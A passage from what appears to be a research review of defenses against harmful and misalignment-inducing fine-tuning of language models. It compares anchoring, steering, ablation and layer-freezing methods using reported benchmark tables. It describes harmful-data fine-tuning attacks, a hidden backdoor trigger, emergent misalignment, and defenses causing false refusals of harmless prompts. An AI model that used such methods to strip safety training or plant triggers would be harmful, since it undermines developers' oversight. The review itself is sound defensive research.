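| Preventive steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 |
| Random mixed-in data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Selected mixed-in data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

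LDIFS did essentially nothing. The KL penalty, preventive steering and selected data each removed at least 90% of the misalignment on every dataset.

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, an appendix lists the KL penalty's score on legal data as 2.96% instead of 2.21%, at the same setting. The ranking of the three best defenses is uncertain, but the gap between them and LDIFS is far too large to be this kind of noise.

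The misalignment rate also leaves out incoherent answers. Mixing selected examples into the legal training data prevented misalignment, but the model still gave incoherent answers to 15% of the general questions. That compares with 23% without a defense, 2% with the KL penalty, and 1% for the original model.

The team repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5 32B, without LDIFS. Selected data at a 5% share worked less well than on the smaller model, leaving 4.0% of answers misaligned after legal training and 7.9% after medical training. Raising the share to 50% cut both rates below 0.5%. Inoculation prompting worked much better than it had on the smaller model, reducing misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 4.5%.

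### What they cost on the narrow task

A company would not normally want to teach a model bad legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues use it as a stand-in for whatever a customer wants to teach, so in their test a good defense prevents the broad misalignment but lets the model learn the bad advice. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to 30 held-out questions from each training domain. Here higher means that the model learned more of the task:

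| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.96 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1.90 |
| None | 51.60 | 22.73 | 51.73 | 16.83 |
| LDIFS | 52.98 | 22.03 | 51.27 | 17.70 |
| KL penalty | 25.69 | 8.73 | 35.77 | 6.57 |
| Preventive steering | 51.28 | 3.93 | 29.67 | 6.17 |
| Inoculation prompting | 53.17 | 18.07 | 52.47 | 14.67 |
| Selected mixed-in data | 52.80 | 21.73 | 52.35 | 18.23 |

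The KL penalty blocked much of the narrow learning on all four datasets. Preventive steering blocked it on the three kinds of advice but not on code. Selected data blocked almost none of it.

Some of the lost learning comes from the strength chosen for each method. On code, a KL penalty of 0.03 instead of 0.1 still prevented 87% of the misalignment and barely changed the narrow task rate, at 50.2%. On medical advice, preventive steering at 1.5 instead of 5 reduced general misalignment to 1.5% and kept the narrow rate at 49.5%. Lowering the strength did not work for legal advice, where preventive steering at a strength of 1 still cut the narrow rate from 22.7% to 13.7% and left 9.5% of general answers misaligned.

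This difference probably reflects how much the narrow task overlaps with the broad misalignment. Writing insecure code is a different activity from giving hostile answers in conversation. But harmful legal advice is a kind of harmful advice, so any method that suppresses harmful advice in general is likely to hinder it too.

When the original model wrote the mixed-in answers, mixing in 5% cut general misalignment after legal training from 25.3% to 2.5%, about as much as the KL penalty did, but the model still gave bad legal advice 23.4% of the time. Both methods copy the original model's outputs, but the KL penalty does so on the legal questions, where the model is supposed to change, while the mixed-in data do so elsewhere.

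Early stopping uses no penalty, but it can also limit learning. In the worst run by Schreiber and Goldstein, the last safe checkpoint had learned only 75% of the task. Across their runs, that checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so a developer would have to test for misalignment throughout training.

### Why LDIFS changed nothing

LDIFS failed to prevent misalignment, but it also failed to slow the narrow learning. The penalty may have been too weak to affect training, or it may have held activations in place on the wrong text. Kaczér and colleagues' runs with different values of λ help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows the results on legal data, in percent:

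| Penalty weight λ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL: general misalignment | 23.50 | 18.38 | 2.96 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| KL: narrow task | 22.10 | 19.57 | 9.20 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| LDIFS: general misalignment | 26.83 | 26.00 | 26.89 | 25.33 | 26.75 |
| LDIFS: narrow task | 21.50 | 21.37 | 20.43 | 22.20 | 22.03 |

A strong penalty should have a visible effect even when it is applied to the wrong text. LDIFS measures distance on the legal examples, so if it had held activations in place there, the bad legal advice should have been harder to learn. Multiplying λ by 100 made no difference to how well the model learned that advice or to its general misalignment. In the two-dimensional example, where the task loss and the penalty use the same units, the same increase would cut the movement from 99% to 50% of what it would be without a penalty.

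The most likely explanation is therefore that the penalty was too weak at every setting. Mukhoti and colleagues searched values up to 100 and chose 10, ten times the largest value in these runs. The two scales aren't directly comparable because Mukhoti and colleagues first divided each layer's activations by their length. But Kaczér and colleagues' formula adds up raw squared differences over all tokens, which should make the penalty stronger. Their code may average the differences instead, or contain a mistake. Reporting how far the activations moved with and without the penalty would show whether it had any effect.

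Until someone does that, these runs don't show that full-state anchoring fails to prevent misalignment or that it leaves learning intact, because a penalty with no effect would give the same results. The image experiments are also evidence against the idea that the task's own text is always the wrong place to anchor. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS only to satellite photographs, and activations also stayed close to the original model's on ordinary photographs and traffic signs.

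### Redefined arithmetic, Faroese and reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless tasks. They designed one of them, OpSwap, to contradict what the model already knows. It asks for simplified arithmetic expressions in which the symbols may have new meanings. Take

(4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2

Under the usual rules this is 6 × 2 − 2 = 10. If + means multiply and × means add, the brackets are 8 and 2, and the answer is 8 + 2 − 2 = 8 in ordinary notation. Harder versions redefine all four symbols.

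Before training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0% to 1% on the three versions with changed rules. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its scores to between 30% and 38%, and every defense except the KL penalty gave similar results. With the KL penalty, the scores stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On the version with the usual rules, fine-tuning with the penalty raised the model's score from 41% to 48%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 37%.

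The direction of this result makes sense, but the formula doesn't predict such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token under the new rules a probability p₀ of only 0.1%. If the penalty measures divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones, the probability that minimizes the total loss is

p = (1 + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is 91%. Measuring the divergence in the other direction gives about 97%. The model should therefore still prefer the new rules at the end of training. The penalty may have been stronger than 0.1 suggests, for instance if the code sums it over tokens but averages the task loss, or one pass through the data may not have been enough. The main OpSwap results cover only one penalty weight, so it's unclear whether a lighter penalty would have let the model learn.

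The second task is reading comprehension in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Exact-match accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty, 48.8% with preventive steering and 39.5% with LDIFS. Five further runs confirmed the gain from preventive steering, with 48.9% against 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the gain from the KL penalty was measured in only one run. It is surprising that steering toward evil helps with Faroese, and Kaczér and colleagues have no firm explanation.

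They chose Faroese as a realistic task that requires a lot of new knowledge. But the starting score of 0% may exaggerate how much the model had to change, since exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Part of the training may have taught the model to copy out a short phrase. Unlike the redefined symbols, Faroese answers don't conflict with anything the original model had learned.

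The third experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to grade-school math problems and training rewards the better ones. These results are averages of three runs on Qwen2.5 3B:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 78.3% |
| With KL penalty, weight 1.0 | 61.3% |
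| With preventive steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 5% mixed-in data | 91.3% |

The model kept almost 90% of the math gain with a KL penalty of 0.1, about half at 0.3, and none at 1.0. A strong enough penalty can therefore block even an ordinary improvement, one that doesn't contradict the original model's behavior the way OpSwap does.

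Preventive steering fails for a different reason. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training data supply the answers, so the evil vector affects only how the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself while the vector distorts its activations. If those answers are bad, there is little good behavior to reward. Preventive steering was one of the best defenses on the four bad datasets, but its success depends on the kind of training.

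### Constraining only the tokens that matter

A penalty on the task's own text can leave most of that text almost unconstrained. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Llama 2 7B chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They therefore limit how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and leave later tokens almost unconstrained.

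Their method gives each training token a weight that shrinks as the model moves away from the original:

weight = 2σ(β × (log p₀ − log p))

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and current models give the token, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start p = p₀, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once the token is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as before, the weight drops to 0.24 if β = 2, but only to 0.95 if β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

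The table compares this with the same method at β = 2 on every token. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which both constrained versions also do. Harmful answers are those given after training on dialogue summaries, and each score in the last three columns follows training on that task:

| Training of Llama 2 7B chat | Harmful answers | Summary score | Database query score | Math accuracy |
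|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 25.5 | 14.9 | 25.5% |
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 51.7 | 99.1 | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8% | 51.9 | 99.1 | 41.6% |
| Strong constraint on early tokens | 3.2% | 50.1 | 98.5 | 37.4% |
| Strong constraint on all tokens | 2.4% | 42.5 | 92.6 | 2.1% |

Constraining every token destroyed the model's math ability, while constraining mainly the early tokens reduced the gain in math by about a quarter and lowered performance on the other tasks very little. So how much learning the constraint blocks depends heavily on where in the answer it applies.

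On benign data, though, the constraint may not be needed. For dialogue summaries, warm-up alone reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8% without hurting performance, and adding the constraint lowered the rate by less than a further percentage point. The constraint alone left the rate at 23.1%. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from the gentler start, which supports the suspicion that ProCon's early penalty works partly by keeping the first updates small. The constraint does matter with 100 harmful examples, where attack success was 89% with warm-up alone and 5% with both.

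*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on this approach but selects tokens by their role instead of their position. It compares the safety-trained model with its base model on harmful questions and protects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most.

### Setting a separate requirement for each example

Developers can also specify the behavior they need directly, without asking the model to stay close to its original state. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, do this for refusal. They start from a helpful but unsafe Llama 7B model and train it to stay close to that model's answers on ordinary instructions, subject to two rules:

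- On every unsafe prompt, the probability of a refusal must be above a threshold.
- On every safe prompt, the probability of a refusal must be below a threshold.

Each training example has its own penalty weight, which rises while the example breaks its rule and can fall once the rule is met. A single weight for all examples has to be large enough for the hardest prompts, so it is larger than the easy ones need.

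The resulting model refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on everyday instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with a rule about the average prompt lowered the win rate by 9%. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from applying the same pressure everywhere. The experiment adds refusals instead of preserving them, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect an already safe model during fine-tuning. Unlike a penalty on the task data, the method also needs labeled unsafe prompts, about 12,000 here.

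### Blocking a concept during training

Another approach lets activations move freely except along directions that represent unwanted concepts. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and find the main directions in which its activations differ from the original model's.
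2. Read the texts on which each direction is most active, and pick the directions that seem to represent something bad, such as crime, violence or secrets.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it with those directions removed from the activations.
4. Use the finished model normally, without removing anything.

The method cut misalignment from training on insecure code by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples instead left more misalignment for the same amount of learning on the narrow task, so the method does more than slow training down.

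A reader's comment on the post points out that preventive steering has a similar effect to ablation, even though it adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it. Both can work because they remove the training pressure to learn the direction. Steering already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the data, and ablation cancels any shift the weights produce along the direction, so in both cases learning the shift no longer reduces the loss.

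Preventing misalignment sometimes also prevents the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed four directions per layer from Qwen2.5 14B throughout fine-tuning, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But with Nadaf's directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was trained on. Nadaf had found these directions by comparing the model's activations when it played a reckless speaker and a cautious one. The bad data may have taught only recklessness, in which case removing the directions left nothing to learn. Insecure code seems easier to separate from the general concepts that kh4dien and colleagues removed, and it was also easier to preserve under preventive steering.

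The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares selected internal features with those of the original model and penalizes changes only in the direction associated with misalignment. The model can still become better behaved, which would be harder with an anchor that penalizes changes in both directions. However, misalignment can return if training goes on long enough.

### When closeness costs learning

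Anchoring most clearly hinders learning when the new task contradicts what the original model would do. A developer can check for this before training by measuring the probability the original model assigns to the desired answers. If that probability is near zero even with several examples in the prompt, as one might expect with redefined arithmetic, an output anchor on those answers will work directly against the task. If the model assigns them a reasonable probability but rarely produces them in the right form, the conflict should be small. Nobody has tested how well this check predicts the effect on learning across many tasks.

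When anchoring conflicts with wanted learning, applying the anchor to other text can avoid most of the conflict, as using the original model's own answers did on legal data. But the customer must be happy to keep the old behavior on the mixed-in questions. If a company wants a new tone or format in every answer, ordinary mixed-in examples would train the model to keep the old one.

Moving the anchor helps least when the wanted change concerns refusal itself. Suppose a hospital wants its model to answer questions about drug overdoses that the original model refuses. The training answers begin with medical information where the original model would begin with "I cannot". Under Qi and colleagues' constraint, if the right first token starts at a probability of 0.1%, its training weight falls to about 9% of its starting value by the time its probability reaches 50%. This reduction in weight stops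 harmful fine-tuning, but it applies equally to the hospital's legitimate examples. ProCon and RefusalGuard would also hinder the change, whatever the reason for it.

The hospital could leave those questions out of the anchor, but it would then have to rely on the model to keep refusing similar questions from people who intend harm. Hounie and colleagues' approach fits this case better because it defines separately which prompts the model should refuse and which it should answer. Someone still has to classify the prompts correctly, since the original model's behavior no longer determines which ones to refuse.

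## Stress tests with harmful data and the anchor in place

When fine-tuning data include harmful answers, every pass through the data trains the model to comply, so an anchor has to counteract this throughout training. Lu and colleagues tested several defenses under these conditions and found that most failed. Their own method anchors only the model's last activation before it starts to answer, on a few harmful prompts.

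Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B. The safety test consists of 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the model's training data, and a moderation model classifies each answer as harmful or harmless.

### When total drift stays constant

In two stress tests, the team trained the model for 600 steps only on 500 harmful examples. One test penalized the distance between the current and original weights. The other used full-state anchoring, which penalizes the distance between the current and original models' activations at every layer.

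| Penalty on | Training step | Distance from original | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Weights | 600 | 0.88 | 73% |
| Activations | 120 | about 35 | 12% |
| Activations | 480 | about 35 | 59% |

In both tests, the model became much more harmful while its distance from the original hardly changed. Each test used only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have delayed this, but it would probably also have blocked ordinary learning. Unrestricted training on harmless movie reviews moved the weights by more than 2 units, over twice the distance at which the harmful run reached 73%. It also moved the activations further than the harmful run did.

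Total drift can hide such a change because it measures how far an activation has moved but not in which direction. Suppose the model is choosing between a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins a harmful answer. Each word's score is the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector w for that word, so the refusal leads by

margin = (w_refuse − w_comply) · h

If training changes h by Δh, the margin changes by (w_refuse − w_comply) · Δh, so only the part of Δh along w_refuse − w_comply affects the choice.

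A drift of 35 in an activation with 4,096 numbers, spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions, comes to 35/√4096, or about 0.55, in each. If w_refuse − w_comply has length 1 and the margin starts at 5, a shift of 0.55 along that direction leaves refusal well ahead, but a shift of 6 against refusal puts compliance ahead. The total drift would still be 35 if the drift in all the other directions together shrank only from 35 to √(35² − 6²), or about 34.5. The main argument for directional anchoring when the data are harmful is that a penalty on this direction alone would rise sharply with such a shift, while a penalty on the total would barely change.

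Lu and colleagues also tested blocking particular harmful directions in the weights. They ran eight training runs, each confined to a different, randomly chosen set of possible weight changes. All eight resulting models gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, and the eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. Blocking a few weight directions is therefore very unlikely to be enough to prevent harmful answers.

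This experiment still doesn't rule out that anchoring a few activation directions could work. A weight change responds to some pattern in a layer's input and shifts the layer's output. Two weight changes that respond to perpendicular input patterns count as perpendicular even if they shift the output in the same way. The eight runs may all have pushed activations away from refusal, in which case one directional anchor could have resisted them all.

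### Anchoring the last layer

Their remedy is called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). It works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, pick a few harmful prompts, eight in the main experiments.
2. Run the original model on each prompt and store h₀, the last layer's activation at the prompt's final token.
3. At every training step, run the current model on the same prompts to get h.
4. Add the average squared distance between h and h₀ to the loss on the user's data.

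total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the stored prompts

The main experiments use λ = 50. With eight prompts, training costs about 7% more. The company running the training doesn't need to know which of the user's examples are harmful, or whether any are.

Training cannot change anything after the last layer, so if h matches h₀ on a prompt, the probabilities for the first word of the answer are the same as before training, however much the earlier weights have changed.

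### Results with 10% harmful data

The main tests mix harmful examples into data for four ordinary tasks: judging the sentiment of movie reviews, classifying news articles, solving math problems and following everyday instructions. Each training set has 1,000 examples (700 for the instructions), of which 10% are harmful, and training lasts 20 epochs. The table gives averages over the four tasks:

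| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70% | 78.07% |
| Vaccine | 62.53% | 73.34% |
| Booster | 62.33% | 73.66% |
| Lisa | 52.45% | 73.50% |
| Constraint on the first few tokens | 25.10% | 76.04% |
| SBR | 5.68% | 78.17% |

Vaccine and Booster make the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning before it trains on the user's data. Vaccine perturbs the model's activations while training it to refuse, and Booster reduces the effect of a simulated harmful training step. Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety examples during fine-tuning and limits how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues proposed the constraint on the first few tokens.

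A rate of 5.68% is close to the lowest this measure is likely to go. In another experiment, models that had just been trained to refuse ordinary harmful requests still scored between 1.6% and 3.2%. The main results don't include the original model's score, so it's hard to say whether SBR preserved the model's caution exactly or slightly raised or lowered it.

SBR's gain in task accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning is not meaningful. It scored between 0.2 and 0.9 points lower on three of the tasks. It scored 2 points higher on everyday instructions, but that test has only 105 prompts, so the difference is about two answers. These results suggest that SBR did not measurably reduce accuracy on these tasks. But none of the tasks required the model to contradict its earlier behavior, so they were unlikely to conflict with the anchor.

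The protection held under several variations. When harmful examples made up 5% to 30% of the data, SBR kept the rate of harmful answers between 4% and 8% on Llama. Averages were similar on Qwen2.5 7B (6.1%) and Gemma 1.1 7B (7.3%). Another test hid a trigger in the harmful training requests so that the model would misbehave only when the trigger was present. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 66% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% under SBR, even though none of the stored prompts contained the trigger.

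SBR stayed effective when training was extended to 50 epochs. With the existing defenses in that comparison, the share of harmful answers exceeded 30% within ten epochs, and in some cases by the fifth.

### Why one stored prompt can be enough

SBR needs few stored prompts. With one, harmful answers fell from 67.8% to about 6%, and the result was similar for three random choices of prompt.

To explain this, Lu and colleagues compared final activations in the original model. They stored the activation for a question about making a bomb and measured its mean squared distance to those for 100 other harmful questions and 100 harmless prompts. The harmful questions were much closer, averaging about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for the harmless prompts. They conclude that harmful requests share a small region of activation space, so holding one activation in place also protects those nearby.

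The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. The harmless prompts were all movie reviews, which differ from questions about crime in format and subject as well as harmfulness. The final activation also determines the next word, and refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. The activations for harmful questions may lie close together simply because the model is about to write the same first word after each one.

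The team argues that a model has so many adjustable weights that training can satisfy a constraint and still restore harmful behavior. This redundancy argument also applies to SBR. Their LoRA settings give about 42 million trainable numbers, while one stored activation fixes only 4,096 numbers and eight fix 32,768. Training could in principle match all the stored activations and still change the answers to every other harmful question. This rarely happened in their experiments, which is good evidence for the method, but the geometry of the last layer doesn't rule it out.

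### The layer test

To check whether the last layer is really necessary, Lu and colleagues moved the same anchor to different depths in the 32-layer model:

| Anchored layer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 30 | 55.9% |
| 32 (last) | 5.8% |

Anchoring layer 30 reduced harm by only about 12 points, although just two layers come after it. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the later layers rebuilding the harmful answer from the anchored activation.

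Two features of the test put the earlier layers at a disadvantage. Activations usually differ in size from layer to layer, so the same λ may constrain layer 2 much more weakly than layer 32, and the team does not report tuning it for each depth. The anchor also covers only the prompt's final token. Two attention steps follow layer 30 and none follow layer 32, so with the anchor at layer 30, the final token can still take in information from earlier tokens, whose activations are free to change. A penalty on every token might therefore do better at layer 30 than this test suggests.

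Experiments that freeze layers instead of adding a penalty also support the general conclusion. Lee, Lee and colleagues studied six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). After harmful fine-tuning, they copied the original model's activations into the damaged one, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which this restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

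In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate fell from more than 90% to at most 1%, even with 18 of the 32 layers frozen. The depth at which copied activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Even when only the last one or two layers could change, four of the six models lost most or all of their refusals. Freezing the layers where researchers can restore a behavior therefore does not necessarily protect it.

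Lee and colleagues' results look slightly better on their second measure, the share of answers that contained no standard refusal but that Llama Guard still rated safe. With the layers frozen, this share rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of those answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Freezing apparently preserved some caution that counting refusals misses.

### Does safety last beyond the first word?

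SBR's guarantee covers only the first token of the answer. Every later token depends on new activations, which the penalty doesn't measure. Safety does seem to last in Lu and colleagues' tests, where the moderation model should flag an answer that begins with an apology and then gives dangerous instructions. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues, as Guo and colleagues found when they supplied the opening words of a refusal.

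Training on harmful data can stop a model from following through on its refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 300 examples of harmful code, without an anchor. On 32 of 110 test requests, the model still gave refusal openings a combined probability of at least 90%. On 22 of those 32, it began with a refusal and then produced harmful content.

The same study tried different ways of protecting refusals while five models trained on harmful data. Like SBR, each version used eight harmful prompts. The table gives the average attack success on requests for malicious code:

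| What the training protects | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 71.9% |
| Every word of a standard refusal | 43.3% |
| Both | 23.1% |

SBR scored 73.1% in the same experiments, almost the same as protecting only the first token's probabilities. This may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with SBR protecting little beyond the first token in tests this severe. Strengthening the first-token anchor did not reliably help. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising its weight from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered attack success from 77% to 47%, but a weight of 3 increased attack success to 92%.

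### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Lu and colleagues did not measure false refusals, and their four tasks include few prompts that look dangerous. The prompts most at risk of false refusal are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If SBR works by protecting the region around each stored prompt, as the team believes, it may also affect harmless requests in that region.

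This wouldn't necessarily make the model refuse them. SBR's target is the original model's activation, whatever response that produces. One of the 24 prompts in the pool asks for the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery, which the original model may well have answered. If so, storing that prompt would help preserve an answer rather than a refusal.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. With SBR, Llama 3.2 3B refused 9.2% of them, compared with 7.6% for the original model. The rate for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B rose from 0.4% to 20.5%. This suggests that SBR makes some models noticeably more likely to refuse harmless prompts. However, the undefended models refused 59% of the XSTest prompts on average, even though they complied with 95% of harmful requests. That result is hard to believe and the paper does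 not explain it, so its false-refusal rates deserve some caution.

### Independent tests

The comparison in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* is also the most direct independent test of SBR. It trained five models on 300 harmful examples and nothing else, then gave them three sets of requests for malicious code. The table gives attack success for all five models and, on one of the three sets, for two of the models separately:

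| | Original | Undefended | SBR | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models and tests | 52.0% | 95.1% | 73.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 25.3% | 97.0% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, HarmBench | 53.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 35.4% |

SBR prevented about half of the average increase in attack success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model closest to the one in Lu and colleagues' experiments, it prevented two thirds of the increase on HarmBench, but on Mistral it prevented none.

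These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the tests were much harsher. All the data were harmful, instead of at most 30%, and the learning rate was 20 times as high. The requests and the judge were also different. The implementation may have differed as well, since Lu and colleagues' formula uses the squared distance but their text calls it a mean squared error. Taking the mean would divide the squared distance by 4,096 and make the penalty much weaker at the same λ.

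Still, Lu and colleagues also used only harmful data in the stress tests that showed other constraints failing, and they never ran those tests on SBR. The independent results suggest that SBR would also have lost much of its effect.

Lisa did better than SBR here, possibly because its safety examples teach complete refusals, although it did much worse than SBR in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But part of its advantage here comes from damage to the model rather than real safety, because the study counts unusable answers as failed attacks. Lisa left Mistral repeating meaningless phrases and unable to solve any of 164 ordinary coding problems.

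Nearly identical setups can give very different baselines. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 movie-review examples, 10% of them harmful, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. They used smaller batches and therefore made more weight updates, yet only 11.4% of the undefended model's answers were harmful, compared with 67.8% in Lu and colleagues' experiment. With the Lisa defense, the rates were 1.9% and 52.5%. Lisa also lowered task accuracy by 18 points in one study and by less than half a point in the other.

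Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge and a wider range of harmful requests. They also specify the chat version of the model, which Lu and colleagues do not. Any of these differences could affect the measured harm rate, so a low rate in one paper can't show that its defense is better than one tested in another.

Two other studies support the reported weakness of Vaccine and Booster. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defenses, including these two, to four models and then trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. All 72 defended runs made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defense kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model, but that model was less capable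 from the start. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* found that Vaccine can make safety worse even when the training data is harmless, and attack success reached 99% in a medical setting.

But these failures are weak evidence against anchoring. Vaccine and Booster are applied before fine-tuning on the user's data and do not constrain it, although Lu and colleagues present them as constraints that training gets around. The stress test on activations is more relevant because its penalty applied throughout fine-tuning.

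Neither Lu and colleagues nor the independent study tested SBR against training data designed to defeat it. Lee and colleagues recommend such tests for any defense that protects a known part of a model, after finding that two defenses that looked effective failed once the attacker knew about them. Until someone tests SBR this way, its low harm rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to it.

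### Why earlier layers were enough in other experiments

ProCon and RefusalGuard reduced attack success with penalties inside the model, and Du and colleagues got better results from anchoring every layer than from anchoring only the last. Lu and colleagues, however, found that anchoring inside the model hardly helped. Differences between the experiments could explain most of this conflict.

The amount of harmful data is probably the most important factor. Complying with harmful requests doesn't lower the task loss on benign data, so training on that data doesn't push the model to work around an anchor. When Du and colleagues added harmful examples, they mixed 100 of them with more than 16,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the data was harmful.

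SaLoRA, a related defense that keeps weight changes away from directions linked to safety, also gave little protection against harmful data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning with SaLoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, attacks on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned with SaLoRA succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA.

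ProCon constrains every answer token at every layer, so later layers have much less freedom than in Lu and colleagues' layer test, which anchored one token at one layer. Asif and Amiri keep the original weights frozen in RefusalGuard, so later layers can't learn a new response to an anchored activation. Their main test also used only ten harmful examples, whereas the stress tests repeated 500 examples dozens of times.

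Lee and colleagues found that a modest increase in harmful data can undo the protection from freezing layers. With the same 18 layers frozen, Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all its refusals after training on five harmful examples and still held up at ten, but had lost them by 25. When they mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data at a 5% share, the model still learned its task and refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests. At a 15% share, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but it can't stop a customer from removing refusals by deliberately adding more.

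## Theory and tests of whether safety and task learning can be separated

Directional anchoring can leave task learning mostly intact only if fine-tuning damages safety along one set of directions and the model learns the task along another. Researchers disagree about whether language models have this structure. They also use "direction" to mean a direction in either activation space or weight space, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

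### The premise in activations and in weights

Let Δ be the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes, and let P be the projection onto the directions an anchor protects. The anchor is both effective and cheap if two conditions hold:

- Most of the damage to safety comes from PΔ, the part of the change along the protected directions.
- Most of the task gain comes from the rest, Δ − PΔ.

In a linear model, the rule for the share of task gain kept implies that the second condition holds whenever PΔ is short compared with Δ. In a real model, even a short PΔ may matter for the task, so testing the condition requires measuring task performance.

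For activations, Δ is h − h₀, which differs from one text to another. For weights, Δ is W − W₀, a single change that applies to every prompt. The two senses meet in a layer's output, which on a given input x shifts by

(W − W₀)x

Replacing W − W₀ with P(W − W₀) confines this shift to the directions in P for every input. A constraint on weights can therefore also limit changes in activations. For example, in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), limiting how far fine-tuning rotated the main output directions of Qwen2.5 3B's weights also kept its activations closer to their starting values.

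*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) look for a safety direction in the weights. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests weights and activations and finds no separate safety directions in either. One theory of why a constraint fixed at the start may fail later concerns weights, and the other concerns activations.

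### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA starts from two public versions of a model, the base model and the chat model that the developer trained from it. For each layer, it subtracts one set of weights from the other:

V = W_chat − W_base

Hsu and colleagues treat V as a record of safety training, although it also contains everything else that turns a base model into an assistant. After someone has fine-tuned the chat model with LoRA, the method replaces the update ΔW in some layers with CΔW, where

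C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects onto the output directions of V. It edits only the layers where ΔW and CΔW differ most in direction, about 11% of them in Llama 2 7B chat and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B. It needs no data and no further training.

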